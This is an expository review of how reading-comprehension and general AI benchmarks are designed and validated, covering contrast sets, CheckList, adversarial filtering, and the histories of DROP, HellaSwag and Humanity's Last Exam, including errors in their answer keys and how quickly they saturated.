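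The researchers wrote these edits without a model because they didn't want the examples to reflect the quirks of a particular system. They thought it acceptable to try a few early edits on a model to see which kinds were worth pursuing, as long as this stayed separate from the real writing. For most of the ten datasets, an edit took one to three minutes.

On DROP, the dataset of questions that need counting or arithmetic, a strong model's F1 fell from 79.9 on the original test to 54.2 on the edited examples. It got every version right in only 39 percent of the sets. Some edits added reasoning steps, while others only changed which of two events came first. The model scored 67.5 on the questions with extra steps and 47.3 on those with reordered events. Extra steps are the usual way to make a question harder, but this one model, on this one dataset, did worse on the order of events, which is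 one of the basic things that the template asks about.

Part of the loss may come from flaws in the edited examples. The researchers tested themselves on examples that their colleagues had edited, and on Quoref their F1 fell from 95.2 to 88.4. The model's F1 fell from 70.5 to 55.4, about twice as much. On the other three datasets they checked, human scores fell by no more than three points.

Contrast sets also inherit the content of the datasets they start from. They are meant to test more thoroughly what the original designers intended to test, so if the designers never asked where people were, the edited questions probably won't either. DROP and Quoref had already lost the questions that an adversary model could answer, and editing the remaining questions doesn't restore them.

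### Very simple questions

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) takes its approach from software testing, where engineers check each function of a program separately. Its method, CheckList, starts from a list of abilities that most language tasks need, such as understanding negation, pronouns and the order of events. The tester writes sentence patterns for each ability, and a program fills them with names and other words to produce many examples.

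In one example, the passage is "Logan became a farmer before Danielle did," and the question is who became a farmer last. A version of BERT with an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD answered "Logan", and it failed 82.9 percent of questions of this kind. It also failed every question with the negation in the question rather than the passage, such as "Who is not an actor?"

In another pattern, one person is described as not a doctor and another as a doctor, and the model must answer who is a doctor. When the doctor was a woman and the other person was a man, BERT wrongly chose the man 89.1 percent of the time. When the roles were reversed, it was wrong only 3.2 percent of the time. BERT was relying on a stereotype about doctors instead of the word "not", and a test that used only male doctors would have missed this.

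These results are strong evidence against relying on people's sense of difficulty, because no designer looking for tricky questions would ask who became a farmer last. They are weaker evidence of how often BERT failed overall, because the published reading-comprehension tests are a selection, and Ribeiro and colleagues say that for another task they chose tests with high failure rates. Some of the passages may also have been harder for BERT because they are only a sentence or two long, unlike the Wikipedia paragraphs in its training data.

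In their most relevant experiment, eighteen participants with experience in language technology each spent two hours looking for faults in a version of BERT that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. All of them could run the model. One group had no further help, another had short descriptions of the abilities to test, and the third had both the descriptions and the tools for generating examples.

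| Average per person | No help | List of abilities | List and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious faults found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list alone more than doubled the number of serious faults that people found. Writers in adversarial collection look for a model's failures much as the group with no help did, and these results suggest that they would find more kinds of failure if they were first told what to cover. The evidence is small, since each group had only six people and the task was different. Participants also judged for themselves how serious each fault was, though someone who had written no tests gave almost the same ratings.

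CheckList's list covers language abilities, and Ribeiro and colleagues offer it only as a starting point. It isn't based on what users of a legal or medical tool need to know. An engineer could write a list based on those needs for a particular product, and a Microsoft team did something similar for its commercial system that detects positive and negative opinions. In about five hours, the team came up with around 30 tests. They found many faults they hadn't known about, even though they already tested the system extensively and customers had been reporting problems for years.

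### Whether a question tests what it was written to test

A designer can state exactly what a question is meant to test and still be wrong about how systems answer it. Sugawara and colleagues give the example of a princess who climbs out of a tower window and ends up in a forest. One question asks where she wandered after escaping. It is meant to check whether the reader knows who "she" is and recognises that climbing out of the window was an escape. But a system might answer "forest" just by looking for a place in the passage, because the question asks "where".

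Their paper has no experiment, but it cites a finding that more than 90 percent of SQuAD's questions can be answered from one sentence of the passage. Drawing on the theory of psychological testing, they recommend that designers write a marking scheme covering six aspects of validity. These include whether the questions cover the full range of skills and whether the scores match results on related tests. They consider it most important that a system reach its answers through the intended steps.

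They suggest three ways to check this. A designer can remove the clue that a question is supposed to depend on, for example by replacing the pronouns with meaningless nouns, and see whether people can still answer. If they can, the question doesn't test pronouns. A designer can also ask about the steps, so that a system has to say who escaped and from where before it gets credit for answering "the forest". The third way is to ask the same question about slightly different versions of the story, as in a contrast set.

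They also explain why filtering works better after the designer has decided what to test. A filter removes whatever a model can predict, including some knowledge that a reader ought to have, and the model can't decide whether a question belongs in the test. If the test is meant to check whether a system notices that a story departs from the usual course of events, the designer should remove questions that ordinary common sense can answer, but a test of common sense itself should keep them.

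### Recent tests of story comprehension

Researchers have built many new story tests since 2020, and some sort their questions by content. For FairytaleQA (2022), which uses children's stories, experts labelled each question with categories from education research: setting, action, feeling, cause and effect, outcome, and prediction (*Advancing Question Generation with Joint Narrative and Difficulty Control*, 2025). These categories overlap a good deal with the template. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (2025) pairs true and false statements about films. In one pair, the true statement is that a character decided to testify only after another character's death, and the false one is that the decision came before it. The annotators' instructions used this pair as an example of what to label as a test of time.

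Researchers can use labels like these to report separate scores for time and motive. The labels don't ensure that the questions cover each story, which is the template's purpose.

Tests on whole novels also sort questions into categories, but not all of the categories reflect what a reader should take from the book. *Storyline Trees* (2026) includes questions about plot, character, relationships and meaning. It also includes "detail" questions, which by definition concern minor information, and questions about how often something occurs in the novel. These last two kinds can test whether a system has kept track of a very long text, but forgetting a minor detail rarely means that a reader has misunderstood the novel.

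Other recent tests are built around a single demanding task. *Towards High-Level Semantic Intelligence* (2026) cites tests in which a system must identify the culprit in a mystery or find a plot hole. A system that can do either must have followed much of the story. If a system fails, though, the designer can't easily tell whether it lost track of a character's movements or followed everything and drew the wrong conclusion.

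*NarraBench* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) is the broadest survey of such tests. It uses theories of narrative to list 50 things that a system might need to understand about a story, such as who the characters are, how events cause one another and whose point of view the narrator takes, and compares this list with 78 existing benchmarks. Only 39 had usable public data, and only 10 of those matched an item on the list exactly. Hamilton and his colleagues estimate that existing benchmarks cover about 27 percent of the list.

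Hamilton and colleagues found several benchmarks for characters' emotions and motives, four for the order of events and one for location. They found none that met their requirements for events themselves, including what causes what, which are central to the template, although researchers had labelled data that could be turned into one. What a benchmark covers also depends on the theory its designer starts from. Hamilton and colleagues' list includes figurative language, suspense and the author's intentions, none of which is in the template. They acknowledge that nobody has tested how much each item on their list matters to comprehension.

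They also criticise how benchmarks mark answers. All but two allow only one right answer per question, yet readers can reasonably disagree about why a character acted or what a story means. A benchmark about motives therefore has to accept several good answers or cover only motives that the text makes plain.

Published scores give little idea of how well today's leading models do on tests of this kind. *LFED* (2024), a set of questions about literary fiction, reports that ChatGPT was the most accurate model in every category. *LFED* partly tests what models remember about novels from their training, so it isn't a pure test of reading. *NovelQA* (2024), which uses novels of more than 200,000 tokens, found that the best models of early 2024 had trouble extracting information consistently from such long texts. Both results are old for this field, and a brief search found no scores for the leading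 models of 2026 on story tests that specify their content in advance. It is therefore unclear how far those models would fall short of a perfect score on a full version of the template.

### Whether tests of the same ability agree

Hamilton and colleagues ran three small open models on seven of the best-matching tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the three of those tests that concern the order of events.

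| Model | Test of Time | TRAM | TRaVelER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.8 | 67.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.2 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.8 | 59.5 | 61.0 |

Gemma appears nearly incapable of ordering events on one test but fairly good at it on another. Llama is the best of the three models on two tests, and Gemma is the best on the other. Some of these numbers may reflect how the models formatted their answers. GPT-OSS scored exactly 0 on TRAM and exactly 100 on a test of emotions, and such extreme results often indicate a scoring problem. Still, a designer's statement that a test measures "order" is not enough to predict how a model will do on it.

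*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, published in September 2026, examined this on a much larger scale. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the ability or safety property each was supposed to measure. They then calculated how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If the benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do.

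Excluding summarisation, which stood apart from the other abilities, tests of the same ability correlated with each other no more strongly on average than tests of different abilities. The difference was 0.00, and it was just as small when the researchers analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

Similar rankings don't prove that the tests measure the same thing. The models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and a much larger model tends to be better at nearly everything, so even tests of different abilities would rank the models similarly. The researchers acknowledge that they did not correct for general ability.

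Individual questions can also measure something other than what their designers intended. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't contain this information, much as with the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reads carelessly, and BBQ's accuracy scores did agree more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias.

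How a test ranked models seemed to depend more on its format than on its stated purpose. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing an ability. When the researchers classified formats only by whether a language model marked the test, the effect of a shared ability disappeared. However, all the tests marked by a language model in this analysis were tests of refusal, so format and ability are hard to separate. The clearest evidence for format is one multiple-choice test of refusal, whose rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of other refusal tests.

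The study provides very little evidence about comprehension in particular. It put only three benchmarks in that group and dropped one of them, BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, because the scores were too high to separate the models. The remaining pair was NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, and RAFT, which has models sort texts into categories, such as hate speech or not. A single statement of what a reader should understand would not naturally lead to both tests.

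So the study is better evidence against broad labels than against content-first design. The researchers assigned the labels themselves because the benchmarks' makers had often described their aims vaguely, and the label "reasoning" covered everything from school mathematics to legal arguments. The template is much more specific. To test whether that specificity helps, two teams could independently write questions about motives for different stories, then check whether both sets of questions reveal the same weaknesses in the same models. The 2020 pilot could not test this because it used one set of questions and one model.

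Even when a test's content is specific, the scoring can fail to measure it. bAbI, the existing dataset that Dunietz and colleagues considered closest to their proposal, has questions about how to get from one place to another. In the study, models were told to answer with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions used required a two-step route, such as "west north", so a model that followed the instruction was marked wrong. Of the 53 models, 47 scored zero on all 52 questions. The researchers left bAbI out of their analysis.

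## What happened to adversarially selected benchmarks in use

Designers began selecting questions by model failure partly because SQuAD had so quickly stopped separating stronger systems from weaker ones. They hoped that tests built this way would last longer, and some are now old enough to check whether they did. DROP is the main reading-comprehension case. HellaSwag, a common-sense test, is an example of a filtered dataset. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of specialist questions in many subjects, is an example of a test whose designers screened questions against much stronger models.

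### DROP

When Dua and colleagues released DROP in March 2019, the best existing system they tried had an F1 of 32.7 and their own reached 47.0, while people scored 96.4. Part of this gap had little to do with comprehension, because about two thirds of DROP's answers are numbers, many of which a reader has to calculate, and BiDAF and other systems built for SQuAD could only copy words from the passage. Dua and colleagues improved on the best existing score by 14 points by adding counting, addition and subtraction to a reading system.

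Screening against BiDAF explains only some of DROP's difficulty. The team looked for Wikipedia passages full of numbers, especially American football reports and history articles, and showed writers examples of the calculations and comparisons their questions should require. BiDAF would have failed many of these questions even without the screening.

Five months later, *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning* (2019) presented a system that used a different method for each type of answer. It scored 79.9 on DROP, closing two thirds of the gap between the first system and people. It later scored only 54.2 on DROP's contrast sets, so some of the progress was specific to the original questions. By May 2020 the best specialised system had reached 89.1 on DROP itself, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3.

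DROP was later used to test general language models, which developers gave only a few example questions. GPT-3 scored 36.5 in this way. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave a score of 80.9 for GPT-4, still below the specialised systems of 2020. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported 92.2 for its R1 model and 83.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Leading general models therefore still differed in their DROP scores almost six years after its release, although systems trained on its questions had made most of the possible improvement within 14 months.

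Some differences in scores between general models may come from how they write their answers. DROP's scoring rule gives no credit if a number doesn't match, however many other words do. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and ran a popular leaderboard, found that its scoring software was rejecting correct answers. The software didn't recognise a number followed by a line break, and it cut off answers at the decimal point. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard.

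The fault there lay in the software. DROP's reference answers look fairly sound, though they were checked only at release. Because DROP asked for arithmetic, people could check its answers. Dua and colleagues collected at least two more answers to each development and test question, and workers marked only 0.7 percent of questions as invalid. Agreement between people, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.81 for numbers but only 0.62 for answers copied from the text.

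### HellaSwag

HellaSwag replaced SWAG, whose simple filters worked for only a few months before BERT scored over 86 percent, close to the human score of 88. *HellaSwag* reported that BERT still chose the right ending 74.8 percent of the time when the researchers removed the start of the caption, and 60.4 percent when they also shuffled the words in each ending. Guessing would score 25 percent. BERT had learned to recognise the style of the machine-written endings.

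Using BERT as the filter didn't fix SWAG. BERT's accuracy levelled off at about 75 percent because the old language model had generated too few endings that BERT couldn't distinguish from human ones. The team therefore switched to a better language model, OpenAI's first GPT, and added passages from the how-to site WikiHow. With BERT-Large as the filter, they produced a test on which BERT-Large scored 47.3 percent and people scored 95.6 percent.

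The filter also selected some false endings that were realistic enough to fool people. On the video captions, people at first got only 60 percent right. The team had workers rate the endings and replaced the false ones that seemed realistic, which raised human accuracy to 94 percent.

The best trained system on HellaSwag had reached 85.6 percent by May 2020, and GPT-4 scored 95.3 percent in March 2023. About four fifths of the gap to human accuracy closed in the benchmark's first year, and the rest took almost three more years to close.

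Surge AI, a data-labelling company, reported in 2022 that 36 percent of the HellaSwag examples it checked contained errors. Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, found typos, ungrammatical text and items with more than one acceptable ending. When they hid the opening text or replaced it with filler, models kept more than 65 percent of their original choices. This suggests that models often pick an ending without relying on the opening text, though the choices they kept were not necessarily correct. The same weakness had undermined SWAG, and filtering with a stronger model had not removed it.

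### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam after leading models passed 90 percent on MMLU. Specialists wrote its 2,500 questions, and several leading models had to fail each one before human reviewers would consider it. Every model had to get a written-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 produced questions that met this standard.

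The best score in the January 2025 paper was 8 percent. Scale AI noted that even the few correct answers might be the result of random variation between runs. Scores then rose quickly:

| Date | System | Score | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Best in the original paper | 8% | No |
| February 2026 | Poetiq's system | 55.0% | Yes |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 57.2% | Yes |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 53% | No |
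| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | Yes |

The figures for Poetiq and GPT-5.5 Pro come from Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, which lists results that developers report. Anthropic published the November score. The June score comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), which ran the text-only questions itself. Tools such as web search can supply facts that a model doesn't know, so scores with and without tools should be tracked separately.

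The exam separated leading models for at least 17 months. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the next model by more than seven points in Artificial Analysis's tests. Scores were closer with tools, and seven systems from five developers, with results dated from February to July, scored between 53.4 and 57.4 percent on Zoom's list. A score in that range on 2,500 questions has a standard error of about one point from chance alone, so the order of neighbouring systems means little.

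### Wrong answers in the exam

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, found published evidence that conflicted with about 29 percent of the answers to text-only biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and weren't required to fully check its accuracy. The exam's makers ran their own check and found that experts disagreed with 18 percent of the answers in a group of biology, chemistry and health questions.

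FutureHouse blamed the incentives. Contributors could win $5,000 for one of the 50 best questions or $500 for one of the next 500, but only if the models failed their questions. When the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing. If 4 percent of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers and the models were marked as failing all of those, 2,800 faulty questions would have reached the reviewers, more than a fifth of the 13,000 they received.

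*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from computer science, about a method in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asks what share of the draft the second model should accept if the two models are identical. The official answer was slightly less than all of it, because computer chips round numbers differently in the two steps. In theory, the right answer is all of it, so a model that understood the method would have been marked wrong.

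Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba had experts review all 2,500 questions with help from models. They approved 668 without changes, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some corrections affected only the unscored explanation that accompanies an answer. The team attempted repairs only in subjects where it could settle the answer reliably, so many questions in engineering and the humanities stayed uncertain because they were hard to verify. The figures therefore don't show that three quarters of the exam was wrong.

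Corrections raised seven models' scores by about 8 to 11 points on the whole text-only set but didn't change the models' order. On the questions whose wording or official answer had changed, scores rose from 8–20 percent to 43–52 percent, and GPT-5.2 moved from third to first. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the reviewers used models' answers as one sign that a question might be faulty.

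Errors in the official answers also limit how much scores can still rise. The 18 percent error rate comes from a few subjects, and the rate elsewhere could be quite different. If it held across the exam, a system that answered every question correctly would score about 82 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2 percent would be close to that maximum.

The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis says it was made by cleaning the original questions with help from research communities. Half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, and 272 include images. Artificial Analysis had previously used the original set's 2,158 text-only questions, so its scores on the two versions aren't comparable. The cleaning should have left fewer wrong answers in the answer key, but the questions still come from a set selected because earlier models failed them.

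The new division into reasoning and knowledge halves makes the scores easier to interpret. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 68 percent and GPT-6 Astra second with 64. Both scored 78 percent on reasoning, so the whole difference came from the knowledge half, where they scored 58 and 50 percent. The four-point lead is therefore irrelevant to a buyer who mainly needs a model to reason about documents.

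### Whether selection made the tests last longer

RACE makes a useful comparison because its makers didn't screen its exam questions against a model. When Lai and colleagues released it in 2017, the best system scored 43 percent and the human ceiling was about 95. The GPT-3 paper lists the best results on RACE, DROP and HellaSwag as of May 2020:

| Benchmark | Adversary | Best at release | Best in May 2020 | People |
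|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | BiDAF | 47.0 (March 2019) | 89.1 | 96.4 |
| HellaSwag | BERT-Large | 47.3 (May 2019) | 85.6 | 95.6 |
| RACE | None | 43 (April 2017) | 90.0 | 95 |

RACE's 2020 score is for its harder part, which comes from high-school exams. Three years after RACE's release, that part had nearly as much headroom as DROP had after 14 months. On these figures, the tests built with an adversary lost headroom faster than RACE, which was built without one.

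That conclusion is unsafe because the benchmarks came out at different times. In June 2018, when RACE was 14 months old, its best score was 59.0, from OpenAI's first GPT model. Over the next two years, language models pretrained on large amounts of text raised that score by 31 points. DROP and HellaSwag came out during this period, so they faced much faster progress from the start. SQuAD 2.0, whose question writers worked without a model, came out in 2018 and lasted only nine months.

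These histories show that a benchmark screened against a model can still saturate quickly, and that a test can stay in use long after people find faults in it. They don't show how long DROP would have lasted without screening against BiDAF, because there is no control group. It might have saturated even sooner, or the arithmetic in its questions might have made it just as hard. The benchmarks differ in subject, format, size and how people set the human score, and any of these could affect how long a test lasts. They are also famous cases, and tests that nobody used or that saturated within weeks are less likely to have a recorded history.

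AdvScore reports a decline for four question sets, but it similarly doesn't show what would have happened to the same questions without adversarial selection.

A better comparison would start with one pool of questions, select some by model failure and others at random, and test new models on both sets for several years. Artificial Analysis already does something close to this with CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics problems. It reports a separate score on a harder test of 40 problems, which leaves out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. It still runs all 70, so it can compare how quickly the scores on the full set and the harder test rise.

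GPT-6 Astra scored 72 percent on the 40 harder problems. If it also solves all 30 easier ones, its score on the full set is 84 percent. Removing the easier problems would then leave it 28 points below a perfect score instead of 16. The rule also removes problems less readily than MMLU-Pro's majority vote, because it drops a problem only if every model on the panel always solves it.

### What raised the scores

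Some of the rise in scores on an adversarially selected test would happen even if models didn't improve. In the blog post *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 imagines a designer who keeps only the 30 percent of questions that a leading model gets wrong. A new model that is equally accurate overall, but makes unrelated mistakes, should score 70 percent on those questions, which would look like dramatic progress from the first model's zero.

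Real models share many of their mistakes, as shash42 acknowledges, so the effect is normally smaller. It was between 11 and 20 points among near-identical models, such as Bartolo and colleagues' retrained adversaries.

Nobody has measured how much of the later rise has the same cause, but it is probably not most of it. Several models had to fail each question, so fewer of the questions were hard for only one model, and newer models have also improved greatly on tests not screened this way. Some of the highest scores are due to tool use. Corrections to the official answers could add several more points if developers use a revised version.

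DROP offers the best evidence on whether such a benchmark leads to lasting methods. Dua and colleagues wanted it to encourage systems that combine neural networks with explicit, step-by-step operations such as sorting and adding. It did for about a year, and those systems raised the score faster than general models could. But each was built around DROP's answer types. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 have no separate component for subtraction, and R1 still outscored the best specialised system.

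Many current models write and run code when they need to calculate, which resembles what Dua and colleagues had in mind, so a defender could reply that the idea survived in another form. But developers had many other reasons to let models run code, and the history of scores isn't evidence that DROP was one of them. HellaSwag's gains came mostly from larger models with more training text, which improved on many other tests at the same time.

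### Whether the scores predict practical reading

These scores matter to people who use reading software only if a model with a better score also reads their documents better. GDP.pdf, a test by Surge AI, is closer to that kind of work than DROP is. It has 100 tasks from ten professional fields, based on 4,592 pages of real documents. Each task has a list of things a good answer must contain, with about 13 items on average. Artificial Analysis (2026) added GDP.pdf to its main index in September 2026 and removed GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, which it considered saturated.

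In October, Meta's Muse Wonder Full had the highest score on GDP.pdf, 33 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5 led on HLE-Diamond. The GDP.pdf score is low partly because an attempt counts only if it meets every listed requirement. A model that met each of 13 requirements 92 percent of the time, with independent errors, would meet all of them in about a third of its attempts.

Different leaders on two tests are weak evidence that the tests disagree in general, because the top models may be close together on both. A proper check would compare the scores of many models. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows a larger mismatch. It scored 37 percent on HLE-Diamond, 31 points behind the leader, but came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of software and system-administration tasks. Someone choosing a model for that work by its HLE-Diamond score would have passed over the best one. But neither Terminal-Bench nor most of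 HLE-Diamond tests reading in particular.

High scores on difficult tests can also hide failures on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 prompts that people find straightforward, in groups of four closely related ones. The five best models answered between 96 and 98 percent correctly on a single attempt. When a model had to succeed across repeated attempts and all four prompts in a group, the average fell to 85.8 percent. Of the remaining mistakes, 73 percent involved seeing something in an image, so the result is weak evidence about text. But a hospital that uses software to read thousands of notes also needs it to get simple things right every time, which a benchmark that discards easy questions can't measure.

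Researchers could check fairly easily whether DROP scores predict how well models do in practice. They could collect the questions that analysts ask about figures in financial reports, have several models answer them, and see whether the models with higher DROP scores make fewer mistakes. They could then check whether RACE scores predict the results just as well. If they did, screening DROP's questions against BiDAF would have added nothing for those analysts.
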